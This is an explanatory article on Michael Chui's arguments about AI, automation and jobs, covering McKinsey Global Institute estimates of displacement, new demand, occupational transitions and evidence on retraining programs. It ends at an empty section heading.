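# Michael Chui on AI, jobs and the transition between occupations

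## Who is Michael Chui, and what does he say about AI and jobs?

Michael Chui is a researcher at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company who has written and spoken since 2015 about how automation affects paid work. In 2017 and 2018, when much of this material appeared, he was a partner at the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the firm's economics research arm. He is now a senior fellow at QuantumBlack, McKinsey's artificial intelligence arm. That title appears on his profile page, McKinsey's *Michael Chui*, which lists publications up to August 2026, and on the speaker page of a Michigan business association, Detroit Regional Chamber's *Michael Chui*.

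Chui trained in computing and cognitive science, not economics. He earned a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems at Stanford, then a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana University, with a dissertation on how people search the web. Before joining McKinsey, he founded a nonprofit internet provider and served as the first chief information officer of Bloomington, Indiana. At McKinsey he advised technology, media and telecom companies. His background fits the research, which starts with the technical question of which pieces of work a machine could do, then turns to wages and employment. He worked on wages and employment with economists, including Susan Lund, another MGI partner.

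Chui makes three claims about AI and jobs, each building on the last. Machines take over activities within jobs well before they take over whole jobs. Whether the total number of jobs then rises or falls depends on how much economies grow and invest. If enough new work appears, the hard part is moving the people who lost their old work into it.

### One occupation, taken apart

An occupation is a kind of job, and an activity is one piece of the work it involves. MGI's researchers divide all paid work into about 2,000 activities. *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, a 2015 McKinsey Quarterly article that Chui wrote with two co-authors, uses the example of a mortgage-loan officer, who processes routine paperwork, reviews the exceptions and advises clients. Software could take over much of the paperwork, leaving the officer more time for exceptions and advice.

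An invented example shows how technical automation potential, adoption and displacement differ. Suppose a lender employs ten loan officers who each spend half the week on paperwork, and existing software, suitably adapted, could do all of it. The occupation's technical automation potential is then 50 percent, the share of current working hours that technology could take over, whether or not the lender has bought any. Adoption is the technology the lender puts to use. If it automates two-fifths of the paperwork, machines take over 20 percent of the officers' hours, and displacement is two full-time jobs out of ten.

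Displacement in this sense is an amount of work, and it does not determine how many people leave their jobs. If faster processing brings in 25 percent more loans, the lender still needs all ten officers. If the number of loans stays the same, it needs eight. Of the two who leave, one might take the same job at another lender. The other might retrain as a care worker, and only that move is an occupational transition.

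McKinsey's reports have not always counted transitions the same way. For McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), Chui and seven co-authors sorted more than 800 occupations into 58 categories and counted only the workers who would have to leave their category. In McKinsey Global Institute's *How will automation affect jobs, skills, and wages?* (2018), a podcast with Chui, Lund gave the example of a nurse who changes specialty, who does not count because she stays inside one category. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a later MGI report without Chui among its authors, count any worker who moves into a different occupation after demand falls in the old one. This includes moves that the 2017 measure leaves out, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

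### The three claims and their limits

Chui argued from the start that machines take over activities before whole jobs. In the 2015 article, Chui and the co-authors wrote that "a focus on occupations is misleading", because machines could do all of the work in fewer than one in twenty occupations but a good part of it in most. This was true of well-paid work too. They estimated that the technology of the time could take over more than a fifth of a chief executive's hours, in activities such as analyzing reports and preparing staff assignments. In the 2018 podcast, Chui gave the example of secretaries, who once took dictation and typed it up and now negotiate schedules and purchases. Chui added that programmers' work was changing in the same way, as software vendors automated parts of it that people used to do by hand.

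An occupation can shrink a great deal even if machines never do all of its work. The imaginary lender, for example, could lose two of every ten officers and still have full-time work for the rest. Chui expected demand for assembly-line workers and office support staff to fall, and the 2015 article warned of job losses and greater inequality.

Chui also distinguishes technical potential from a prediction of unemployment. In a December 2017 CXOTalk interview, *AI Research*, he said that existing technology could in theory take over activities that fill roughly half of paid working time, but immediately added that this did not mean 50 percent unemployment tomorrow. Companies need time to develop the technology, and a machine usually has to cost less than the worker before anyone buys it. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), which Chui co-wrote, likewise describes its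 technical estimate as "not a forecast of job losses".

So the number of jobs depends on demand, as it did for the lender. Chui told the interviewer that there would probably be enough work to offset the work lost to automation, because of rising incomes, aging populations that need care, and spending on technology, buildings and energy, among other things. But this depends on demanding conditions. "None of this will happen by itself," Chui and his co-authors wrote in the 2017 report, which they said presented scenarios rather than forecasts. They thought some advanced economies might need extra investment to avoid a shortage of jobs. They also said full employment would require most displaced workers to find new work within a year.

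The claim about demand also leaves open how well the new jobs will pay. Chui raised this himself in the podcast, using the example of the Luddites, the English workers who fought the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. He said people joke about them, but "they weren't wrong," because wages for workers displaced by machines stagnated for a few decades. He thinks pay is partly a social choice, and pointed out that some countries choose to pay teachers, nurses or senior public officials more than the United States does.

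Chui also thinks growth depends on automation, because aging countries will have too few workers to keep raising living standards without it. In McKinsey Global Institute's *The digital future of work*, a video from a conference in New York, he named slow adoption as a concern. But the faster adoption he wants for the sake of growth would also make the transition harder. In the 2017 scenarios, 375 million people had to change occupational category under the fastest adoption, compared with 75 million in the middle case. Chui is open about this, but a country could do well on his measure of growth and still fail its displaced workers.

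Chui focuses on the movement of workers between jobs, speaking of "mass redeployment" rather than mass unemployment. By this he means getting displaced people into other work, with retraining where they need it. He does not claim that an orderly procedure for doing so exists. In the CXOTalk interview, he said that nobody had fully solved retraining at scale for people past the first two decades of life. He also treated whether displaced workers find another job and how much it pays as separate questions. He warned against taking comfort from a slow average pace of change, because a change that takes decades across an economy can reach a particular worker quickly.

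### "Enthusiastically optimistic"

At the end of the 2018 podcast, the host, Peter Gumbel of MGI, asked whether to be optimistic or pessimistic about the next ten or 15 years. Lund was "cautiously optimistic". Chui first expressed concern that "we don't necessarily know exactly how to get through this transition". He said without hedging that people were going to lose their jobs, which he called painful and difficult. But he was also "enthusiastically optimistic because we need this productivity badly". He argued that aging would leave too few workers for the growth everyone wants, so the economy needed all the robots and AI it could get. After that, Chui said, "we just need to be able to redeploy labor" into whatever work comes next.

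Chui's enthusiasm rests on the need for productivity. That is a good reason to want the machines, but it isn't evidence that the people they displace will do well afterwards. For that he had only the historical record that societies have managed it before, and earlier in the same conversation he had granted that the future need not resemble the past. He had also said that his only ground for optimism was that "the future is made up of choices we can make today". Together, the two remarks mean something like this: the benefits are worth having, some losses are certain, and whether the people who lose out recover is up to us. That is much less optimistic than the phrase people are likely to remember. The word "just" in "we just need to" understates the difficulty.

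### Whose view, and who pays for it

Much of what is attributed to Chui comes from reports with many authors. He is listed third of eight on *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* and fifth of seven on *Agents, robots, and us*. He was willing to publish the findings under his name, but readers can't tell from the author list which sentences he wrote or which points he argued against during drafting.

This hardly matters for Chui's position in 2017, because the interviews provide a check. Speaking alone to CXOTalk, he went through all three claims in order, in a single answer, and they match the report published a few weeks before. He said "we" nearly throughout, so the ideas may well have begun with a colleague, but he plainly held them. The podcast needs more care, because Lund and Chui finish each other's arguments in it. Lund is the one who cites the bank tellers whose numbers grew after cash machines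 arrived, and who describes midcareer retraining as the defining challenge of a generation.

The later reports provide less evidence about Chui himself. According to the 2025 report, MGI's directors and partners make its editorial decisions, and Chui was no longer on either list. When McKinsey presented that report in The McKinsey Podcast's *The rise of the human–AI workforce*, the guests were two of his co-authors, Alexis Krivkovich and Anu Madgavkar. It is fair to assume that Chui endorsed the report, but not that each shift of emphasis in it reflects a change in his views. *Workforce in motion* shares two authors with the 2025 report, but it is evidence of where McKinsey's research went next, not of how Chui's own thinking developed.

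McKinsey also has a financial interest in its findings. It sells advice on AI, and its research reports tell executives that AI matters a great deal and that benefiting from it takes large organizational change. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* raised this concern in 2026. It said the recommendations in a McKinsey report on productivity, such as redesigning workflows, "map almost exactly" onto the long projects that the firm sells. The article left open whether McKinsey had found out what works or had framed its findings to suit its services. That report was not one of the jobs studies, but the same concern applies to them, since Yee and colleagues also make the economic gains depend on redesigning workflows. The 2015 article put the benefits of automation at typically three to ten times the cost, a figure that would also help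 sell McKinsey's services.

MGI replies that McKinsey's partners pay for all its research and that no business, government or other institution commissions any of it. That addresses the suspicion that a client bought a conclusion. It does less to address the suspicion that the research serves McKinsey's own interests, because the partners who fund it profit when companies buy advice on AI. Chui described MGI to CXOTalk as "an investment by our group of global partners", and said he learned how companies use AI partly from colleagues who serve clients on it. McKinsey's consulting work gives him a real advantage in access, but it also creates the conflict of interest.

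The commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong. The 2017 report includes bad news that marketing material would leave out, such as hundreds of millions of displaced workers and a warning about wages, although alarming findings can also help sell consulting. Readers have more reason to doubt the claims about the size of the gains and the need to reorganize, where the commercial interest is most direct, than the claim that displaced workers will struggle to change occupations.

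The statement about funding covers MGI, but Chui has moved to QuantumBlack, a business that serves paying clients. According to McKinsey's staff directory, one QuantumBlack leader advises drug makers, medical technology companies and private equity firms. The newest item on Chui's publication list, a survey of how companies use AI dated August 2026, came out under McKinsey & Company's name rather than MGI's, so the funding statement does not cover it.

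## Why does he expect enough work when machines could do half of today's?

Chui argues that machines will take decades to do the half of today's work that they could do in theory, and that economic growth will meanwhile create new kinds of paid work. In 2017 he and his MGI colleagues estimated how much work machines could do, how much of it employers would automate by 2030, and how many jobs new spending might create. His conclusion depends mostly on the last estimate, although the first is the one people quote.

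### What machines could do

For the 2015 McKinsey Quarterly article, Chui and his co-authors compared roughly 2,000 activities in the US economy with 18 capabilities that work might require, from fine motor skills and moving through physical space to sensing emotion and producing natural language. They judged whether the best technology of the day had each capability at the level an activity needed, and adjusted that level for work in unpredictable settings. By this estimate, machines could do 45 percent of paid activities, which accounted for about $2 trillion in annual wages.

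The share is high partly because most paid work requires less creativity than people might like to think. Only 4 percent of activities needed creativity at the level of a median person, and 29 percent needed that level of skill in sensing emotion. Language was a bigger obstacle to automation. The researchers estimated that machines could do another 13 percent of activities if software could process and understand language as well as a median person. In January 2017 MGI extended the analysis worldwide in *A Future That Works*, which Chui also co-wrote, and estimated that machines could do about half of all paid activities. By 2025 the US estimate had reached about 57 percent of work hours (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

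Machines could do half of all work activities, but they could take over very few occupations entirely. In about 60 percent of occupations, they could do at least 30 percent of the activities.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had earlier scored whole occupations. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with help from machine-learning researchers, and trained a statistical model on those labels. The model then gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers. This figure counts all the workers in those occupations, whereas McKinsey's similar figure of 45 percent counts only the hours that software could take over. Frey and Osborne put loan officers at 98 percent, for example, so every loan officer is part of the 47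 percent.

McKinsey's method better describes what happens inside a job, since few jobs consist of one kind of work. But it assumes that employers can separate a job's activities cleanly. A loan officer who no longer handles routine applications may get worse at spotting unusual ones, and scoring each activity separately would miss that. Neither method predicts when anyone will buy the machines.

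### How much employers would hand over

Chui told CXOTalk that employers might not automate half of today's activities until about 2055, and that MGI also had scenarios in which this happened 20 years earlier or 20 years later. Someone who was 30 in 2017 would be 48 at the early date and 88 at the late one. McKinsey has since moved the 2055 estimate earlier.

A new technology takes time to develop, regulators and the public have to accept it, and it has to cost less than the workers it replaces. Chui stressed that new technology starts out expensive and gets cheaper, while the wages it competes with differ around the world. A hypothetical system might cost $20,000 a year and do the work of one clerk. An employer who pays clerks $40,000 has a reason to buy it now. If its cost halves every four years, an employer who pays clerks $5,000 would have no such reason for eight years.

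This is largely why the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) report on jobs lost and gained projects, in its middle scenario, that automation will displace 9 percent of current work in India and 26 percent in Japan by 2030. Japan also has a lot of manufacturing, much of it in predictable settings that suit machines. Employers may also automate to improve quality or achieve performance that no person can match. MGI acknowledged that these motives could speed up adoption, particularly where wages are low.

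Across the 46 countries in the study, estimates of adoption by 2030 ranged from almost nothing to 30 percent of hours worked, with a midpoint of 15 percent. The researchers projected a workforce of 2.66 billion in 2030, so the midpoint is equivalent to 400 million full-time jobs and the top of the range to 800 million. The midpoint works out to roughly one percent of the world's work each year, far less than the half that machines could do.

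The multiplication assumes that every hour a machine takes over removes an hour of paid work, which MGI called a "strong assumption". Employers often give people something else to do. The imaginary lender would count as having displaced two jobs even if extra business let it keep all ten officers. The calculation probably overstates the losses on this point, which helps Chui's case.

### Where the new jobs would come from

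When a machine makes something cheaper to produce, customers pay less, employees earn more, or owners keep a larger profit. Whoever gets the savings can spend them, often on something unrelated to the original business, and people have to produce that too. This is the main reason Chui and his colleagues expect higher productivity to create work, and why the new jobs tend to appear in other industries.

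MGI's example was the personal computer, which it estimated had created 19.3 million American jobs since 1980 and destroyed 3.5 million, a net gain of nearly 16 million. About 90 percent of that gain was in occupations that use computers outside the computer industry. The estimate is generous because it counts jobs such as financial analyst and call center representative, and some of those people would have had similar work without the computer. MGI also found that US employment and productivity had both risen over every ten-year period since 1960. This shows that the two can rise together, but the US population grew throughout, so employment would probably have risen anyway.

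The McKinsey Global Institute researchers estimated demand for labor through 2030 from seven sources. In the trendline scenario, current spending patterns continue. The step-up scenario adds investment that governments, companies and households could choose to make. The table combines two of the sources, buildings and infrastructure.

| Source of demand | Trendline, million full-time jobs | Added in step-up, million full-time jobs |
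|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes | 300–365 | not modeled |
| Health care for aging populations | 50–85 | not modeled |
| Developing and deploying technology | 20–50 | not modeled |
| Buildings and infrastructure | 20–80 | 115–200 |
| Energy transition and efficiency | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Paying for housework and care that people now do unpaid | not modeled | 50–90 |
| Total | 390–590 | 165–300 |

With both columns added together, the range is 555 to 890 million jobs.

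Rising incomes provide well over half of the trendline jobs. The researchers took their income growth from outside economic forecasts, in which world consumption rises by $23 trillion between 2015 and 2030, mostly in emerging economies. They assumed this growth and worked out how many people it would employ, so they did not show that automation would produce enough growth to replace the jobs it removes. They admitted that the assumption might be too optimistic, since growth in nearly all advanced economies had fallen short of forecasts over the previous decade.

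It also matters where incomes grow, because a new middle-class household in India mostly creates jobs for other people in India. Some of the demand reaches richer countries through trade, but unevenly. Exports could account for more than 40 percent of Germany's net new jobs from rising incomes, but at most 3 percent of America's.

I would be wary of the last source in the table too.

 

Paying for childcare turns unpaid work into a job, but parents usually pay for it so they can take jobs themselves, which also adds workers.

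### Setting the gains against the losses

Chui told CXOTalk there would be enough demand for labor "even net of the things that might be automated". MGI's total of 390 to 590 million jobs is the number gained before subtracting those lost, though a listener could take his remark to mean otherwise. MGI accounted for losses separately in its country comparisons, where it set jobs created against jobs displaced and the change in the labor force.

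The gains assume adoption at the midpoint, so the right comparison is with 400 million, not the 800 million of the fastest scenario. Faster adoption would let machines do more of the new work, which would reduce the gains, but it could also raise incomes and therefore demand. The published totals don't cover that case, so readers can't tell from them whether there would be enough work.

At the midpoint, the trendline result ranges from a shortage of 10 million jobs to a surplus of 190 million. With the step-up investment, the surplus is between 155 and 490 million. But people who have yet to start work will also need jobs, and MGI expected India's labor force alone to grow by 138 million by 2030. Accounting for just those additional workers, the trendline result ranges from a shortage of about 150 million jobs to a surplus of about 50 million.

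MGI also expected 8 to 9 percent of the 2030 workforce, or between 210 and 240 million people, to be in occupations that did not yet exist. It based this on a study by the economist Jeffrey Lin, from which it took a rate of 0.56 percent a year for the United States, or a little more than 8 percent over about 15 years. MGI treated these jobs as additional to the seven sources, which is questionable. Somebody has to pay the people in new occupations, and MGI had already allotted the growth in consumer spending to existing ones. If customers spend the same money on something new, MGI has counted part of the gain twice.

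In McKinsey Global Institute's middle scenario, automation displaces 39 million American jobs and the labor force grows by 15 million, so the United States needs 54 million new jobs. The seven sources provide about 40 million, even with the step-up investment. New occupations, at 8 to 9 percent of a workforce of 166 million, would add another 13 to 15 million, just enough to close the gap. Japan is in a similar position. Germany and China have enough work on current trends, partly because their workforces are shrinking.

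Chui's statement that "we still see plenty of work for people to do" was therefore better supported for the world than for the United States, where full employment required investment that nobody had committed to and new occupations that could not be identified. The 2025 report that Chui co-wrote did not update this part of the calculation. According to the news site Market Realist, whether new demand would absorb displaced workers was outside the report's scope.

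### Too few workers and too few jobs

Chui expects aging to cause a shortage of workers and also to create jobs in health care. MGI expected at least 300 million more people aged 65 or over in 2030 than in 2014, and expected this to increase demand for doctors, nurses and home health aides.

An economy can grow because more people work or because each of them produces more. Where the workforce shrinks, as in Japan, all growth has to come from higher output per worker, which is the argument for needing robots as well as workers. Without machines to raise output, there would be less income to spend and less money for care. A shrinking workforce also means a country has to find fewer jobs.

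This argument works well for Japan, Germany and China. It is much weaker for India, Mexico and the United States, whose workforces MGI expected to grow and where aging alone does not remove the need for tens of millions of extra jobs. The care jobs also need funding, in many countries from taxes, and MGI did not model how tight public budgets would affect employment. A country can also have too few home health aides and too few jobs for payroll clerks at the same time, and the shortage of aides does not help a displaced clerk who cannot or will not do that work.

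### Does growth have to produce jobs?

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has studied this question for years, often with Pascal Restrepo. Chui interviewed him in April 2021 for the McKinsey Global Institute podcast episode *Forward Thinking on technology and political economy with Daron Acemoglu*. The interview is a useful test of Chui's reasoning because Acemoglu accepts that growth can replace lost work but disputes that it necessarily will.

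Economists have usually modeled technology as making workers more productive, which tends to raise their wages in the end. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead treat production as a collection of tasks. When a machine takes over a task from workers, a smaller share of income goes to labor. Two effects can make up for this, though neither is guaranteed to be large enough. The machine may cut costs so much that the firm expands and hires people for the remaining tasks, or new tasks may appear that people do better than machines.

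The imaginary lender shows why new demand depends on the size of the saving. Its ten officers earn $60,000 each, and the software replaces two of them, saving $120,000 in wages. If the software costs $10,000 a year, the lender is $110,000 better off and can cut its fees and look for more customers. If the software costs $110,000, the same two jobs go but the lender gains only $10,000, and hardly anyone borrows more as a result. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for machines that replace workers but save little money.

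In the McKinsey Global Institute transcript, Acemoglu argued that the balance between automation and new tasks had changed around 1980. Automation was common in the 1950s and 1960s, but new tasks offset it, and the pay of nearly all groups of American workers rose by 2 to 2.5 percent a year after inflation. Similarly, when farming mechanized, factories and offices had hired clerks, engineers and maintenance staff. Since 1980, automation had sped up while new tasks lagged behind, and the real earnings of some groups of less-educated men had fallen by as much as a quarter. Acemoglu acknowledged that trade, the minimum wage and weaker collective bargaining had contributed, but said technology mattered most.

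Slow productivity growth was central to Acemoglu's case. He argued that productivity should have surged if machines were bringing large savings, yet its growth over the previous two and a half decades had been some of the slowest in US history. Chui agreed that the slowdown was "unquestionably" a problem. The slowdown is hard to reconcile with the 2015 estimate that automation typically returns three to ten times its cost. But Chui had said in December 2017 that very few companies were using AI at scale, so weak productivity growth up to 2021 is better evidence about earlier software and robots than about AI.

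Chui and Acemoglu were closer on new tasks than one might expect. Chui brought up the popular claim that 60 percent of the jobs in 20 years will be ones nobody has heard of, and said that MGI's work pointed to a rate "quite a bit slower than that". Acemoglu replied that this was exactly the imbalance he meant. MGI's figure of 8 to 9 percent is consistent with Chui's remark. But it comes from a period when, according to Acemoglu, there were too few new tasks to protect wages, so it offers little reassurance about the next period.

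MGI and Acemoglu proposed different remedies. MGI's step-up scenario takes the technology as given and adds spending, for instance on housing and infrastructure. Acemoglu wanted to change which machines companies build and buy. He estimated that an American firm paid about 5 percent tax on a machine that replaced workers and 25 to 30 percent on the workers, a gap that had widened since the 1990s and encouraged firms to automate even where it saved little.

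The 2017 job count cannot settle this disagreement, because MGI held each occupation's pay at its current level. An economy could create all 590 million trendline jobs and still pay many people less than before. MGI's second model, which lets wages adjust, reached full or nearly full employment by 2030 in all six countries studied. But if displaced workers took years to find new jobs, average wages ended up lower than they would otherwise have been.

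## Why does he call moving workers the hard part?

Chui drew his contrast between mass unemployment and mass redeployment for CXOTalk in December 2017. Nine months later he repeated it to the news site Axios (2018), calling redeployment a grand challenge for society over the next several decades.

Mass unemployment and redeployment call for different remedies. A government facing mass unemployment would try to create jobs or support people who have none. In redeployment, vacancies exist, but a former payroll clerk may lack the training for them, live too far away, or have to accept much lower pay.

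### Who has to change occupation

To estimate how many people would have to change occupational category by 2030, the McKinsey Global Institute researchers compared job losses with job gains within each of their 58 categories. One category holds nurses, physician assistants and pharmacists, and another holds administrative assistants. Nobody has to leave a category if new demand replaces all the jobs that automation removes, but if the category shrinks, the difference is the number of people who must find a different kind of work.

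Suppose an invented region has only office work and care work. By 2030, automation removes 15,000 office jobs and 5,000 care jobs, while new demand adds 10,000 office jobs and 30,000 care jobs. Machines have displaced 20,000 jobs' worth of work, but only 5,000 people have to move from office work to care work. If automation doubled and demand stayed the same, displacement would double to 40,000 jobs, but the number of people who had to leave office work would quadruple to 20,000, because the new office jobs were already filled.

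The same arithmetic helps explain MGI's worldwide totals. Between the middle and the fastest scenario, displacement doubles, but the number of people changing category rises fivefold. The table assumes that spending follows current trends and shows how uneven the changes are.

| | Workforce in 2030, millions | Must change category, middle scenario, millions | Must change category, fastest scenario, millions | Share of workforce, fastest scenario |
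|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 166 | 16 | 54 | 32% |
| Japan | 59 | 11 | 27 | 46% |
| Germany | 37 | 3 | 12 | 33% |
| China | 757 | 12 | 102 | 13% |
| India | 612 | 3 | 38 | 6% |
| Mexico | 68 | 1 | 7 | 10% |
| World | 2,661 | 75 | 375 | 14% |

Advanced economies have about a sixth of the workers but, in the middle scenario, nearly two-thirds of the people who must change occupational category. They automate more, and their slower growth creates fewer jobs in the shrinking categories.

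A net figure like this can overstate or understate how many workers have to change occupations. Some categories will shrink without anyone having to retrain, because older workers retire and young people choose something else. But a category can also grow nationally while it collapses in one town, where workers who cannot move may have to change occupations.

None of these numbers is a forecast of unemployment. ImpactAlpha, an investing news site, took the 400 to 800 million displaced to mean "a roughly 15% job loss worldwide". But that 15 percent is the displacement in the middle scenario, before counting new jobs, and it matches only the lower figure. Press reports that 800 million people would be left jobless made the same mistake with the most extreme case. MGI contributed to the confusion by writing that 400 to 800 million "individuals" could be displaced, though a footnote explained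 that it was counting full-time equivalents. The 75 to 375 million are included in that total.

### What happens if finding a job takes years

The researchers used their second model to study what happens to people between one job and the next, which job counts can't show. It is a general equilibrium model, in which output, employment and wages all adjust. They took the number of displaced workers and the investment firms would need from the middle automation scenario for six countries. They assumed that firms that automate produce the same value of output with fewer people, and that the investment lifts growth in the short term. They then used historical data to set how quickly displaced workers find new jobs, and compared the results at different speeds with a baseline.

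If displaced workers find jobs within a year, their output adds to what the machines produce. The economy stays at full employment, and wages grow faster than in the baseline. If some take years, unemployment rises in the short to medium term. Employers then have more applicants for each vacancy and less reason to raise pay. Unemployment eventually falls, but average wages in 2030 are still below the baseline, which could hold back spending and growth.

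A rough calculation, much simpler than MGI's model, shows why it matters how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. In the middle scenario, automation displaces 39 million American jobs over 14 years, or about 2.8 million a year. If each of those jobs puts one person out of work for a year, about 1.7 percent of the workforce is between jobs at any time because of automation. If the search takes three years, the same number of displaced jobs leaves 5 percent of the workforce between jobs.

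The researchers set the speed of re-employment themselves, so the model gives no reason to expect the good outcome. The recovery in employment by 2030 is also less reassuring than it seems, because models of this type usually bring the labor market back into balance by design. The wage finding is more useful, because the model projects lasting harm even though it tends toward recovery.

### Why history offers only partial comfort

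Chui gives the usual reply to fears about automation, which is that people left farming without permanent mass unemployment. In the 2018 McKinsey Global Institute podcast, he said that agriculture's share of American workers fell from 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent a century later, and that the country did not end up with 35 percent unemployment. The shift was faster in China, where a third of the workforce left agriculture between 1990 and 2015.

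But much of that movement happened between generations. Young people left farms for factory jobs in the cities, while many of their parents went on farming. The McKinsey Global Institute researchers noted this difference and expected that advanced economies would have to retrain people in mid-career, which they found had rarely been done on a large scale. In the podcast, Lund described the typical case as someone with a mortgage and children who cannot spend two years earning an associate's degree. Her example illustrates Chui's warning that even a change that is slow across an economy can happen quickly for an individual worker.

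The historical record on pay is even worse. Chui's remark about the Luddites matches research by the economic historian Robert Allen, which MGI cited. Wages in England stagnated for decades while productivity rose. Pay later caught up with productivity and overtook it, but conditions eased only after substantial reforms. A weaver who lost work at 30 could easily have died before the recovery. Chui asked how to stop this from happening again and did not claim that the market would prevent it.

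At 2017 wage levels, his colleagues expected most American job growth in well-paid occupations, some in low-paid ones such as nursing assistant, and the largest declines in between, a pattern economists call wage polarization. In their scenarios, demand for US workers with only a secondary education fell by 12 percent on current spending trends and by 2 percent with extra investment, much of it in construction. Demand for college graduates rose by 6 to 12 percent. Lund worried that people who could not get the skilled jobs would compete for a shrinking number of unskilled ones and push pay down there too. A displaced worker could therefore find a job within the year and still be considerably worse off.

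Public spending on worker training had fallen in most rich countries since 1993, and American companies had cut theirs too. Chui told CXOTalk that when he met with a workforce board in a large US city, they found that far less was spent on people who had left formal education than on schools and colleges. Employers were unlikely to make up the difference for the workers most at risk. Axios reported a World Economic Forum survey in which two-thirds of large companies planned to retrain only their most highly skilled staff.

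### What Chui would do about it

Chui declined to name a single remedy and called for "all of the above" from governments, employers and workers. According to the 2017 report he co-wrote, many countries would need an effort on the scale of the Marshall Plan, the American program that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. The effort would combine sustained investment, new forms of training and income support. The comparison conveys urgency, but the report's summary contained no cost estimate and did not specify who should pay.

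Chui's favorite comparisons are with past investments in education. Secondary schooling was far from universal in the United States in 1900. The high-school movement campaigned to change that, and enrollment among 14- to 17-year-olds rose from 18 percent in 1910 to 73 percent in 1940. After World War II, the GI Bill paid for just under eight million veterans to go to college or retrain. Chui asks what the equivalent investments would be now.

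Both examples show that a country can pay for education on a huge scale. They are weaker models for retraining a 50-year-old truck driver, because the high-school movement reached people before they started work, and most veterans were young and starting over anyway. The GI Bill is the closer model, and it helped that the government also paid veterans a living allowance while they studied.

Chui also wants people to acquire what he calls metaskills, which include flexibility, resilience and, above all, the ability to "learn how to learn". He thinks schools and employers can train these, though he did not explain how. He said in the McKinsey Global Institute podcast that software could work out which order of topics suits each student, but he cited research suggesting that the students who struggle most need more time with a live instructor. If that is right, cheap online courses will be least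 useful to the people with the greatest need for retraining.

For people whose new jobs pay badly, Chui suggested subsidies such as the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-paid American workers through the tax system. He likes it because it both raises incomes and rewards work. The credit would help a machinist who becomes a nursing assistant, but it would do nothing for him during a year without earnings. It would also do little for someone whose pay falls from $90,000 to $60,000.

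### The argument about basic income

When a CXOTalk viewer asked about a guaranteed minimum income, Chui replied that one rationale for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, "gives up too early". That rationale assumes machines will take everybody's job, so people will need another source of income. Chui rejects that premise. In his argument about aging, he said that half of the economic growth of the previous 50 years had come from more people working, so rich countries needed people to keep working.

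He also objected that a basic income would be expensive in a developed country and would not be aimed at getting people into work. In a developing country, he said, it might guarantee people a minimum income and give them more freedom in choosing a job. He hoped that working hours would keep falling, as they had for more than a century, though not to zero.

The 2017 report was more open to basic income. It said that permanent policies to supplement incomes from work might be needed, and listed basic income among several options "being explored", along with broader minimum wage policies and pay rises tied to productivity. This doesn't quite contradict Chui, because the report was discussing low wages, whereas his sharpest remark was about mass joblessness. When he turned to low wages, he preferred a targeted subsidy.

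His reply doesn't address one argument for basic income. Someone can accept that there will be plenty of jobs and still want a guaranteed income so that displaced workers can afford to train for them. A temporary payment to people in training would do this more cheaply. That is probably the better answer for Chui, but he did not give it in the interview.

### Does retraining work?

Chui's position depends on retraining working for ordinary displaced workers, and the largest American trial of the standard public program is discouraging. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, followed more than 30,000 people in 28 areas. Local job centers offered each person one of three packages at random: basic services such as job listings, those services plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus funding for training. One-to-one help raised earnings,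 but the offer of training money added nothing measurable over the following 30 months. This may be partly because many people in the other two groups found training elsewhere, and because those who trained spent some of the period studying instead of earning.

Programs that train people for a particular industry have done much better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that screen applicants, teach skills that local employers want in fields such as health care or information technology, and help with the job search. Participants later earned about an eighth to a third more than similar applicants who were randomly excluded, mostly because they moved into better-paid occupations. These programs are close to the redeployment Chui has in mind, and their results support his remark to CXOTalk that "there are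 successes out there" to build on.

Those results are hard to generalize because the programs select people who seem likely to finish and get hired. They also mostly serve low-wage workers, often young ones, for whom almost any skilled job is a step up. A displaced 52-year-old bookkeeper has more pay to replace and fewer years to do it. And if every city trained medical technicians at once, graduates would compete with each other for the same vacancies.

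The best reply comes from a program for people who had lost established jobs. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for American workers hurt by imports. Some government investigators approved petitions more readily than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers assigned to stricter or more lenient ones. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade, so the program did not permanently restore careers, but it helped people through the worst of the loss. It also combined training with income, which the standard program largely does not.

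*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, used records of about 1.6 million spells in federally funded job programs from 2012 to 2023 to compare people who trained with similar people who received only help in looking for work. Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, but by about a quarter less than it did for workers from less exposed occupations. Among the highly exposed workers, those who trained for jobs that make heavy use of AI gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training, which casts some doubt on the common advice to retrain for AI work. However, people who choose training may be more determined than those who don't, and matching on past earnings cannot fully correct for this. Nearly all the records also predate any large effect of generative AI.

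Capacity may be a bigger obstacle than effectiveness. Those 1.6 million spells took 12 years to accumulate. In MGI's middle scenario, 16 million Americans would have to change occupational category in 14 years, or more than a million a year. In the fastest scenario, nearly four million a year would have to.

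## Did generative AI change his position, and do events fit it?

Chui developed his three claims when software was still poor at handling ordinary language. Generative AI, in wide use since late 2022, changed his estimates a good deal. In the reports he has signed since then, he and his co-authors expect machines to do more, sooner, and in higher-paid jobs. They still expect activities to change before whole jobs disappear, and still treat the move between occupations as the hard part.

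### What moved in 2023

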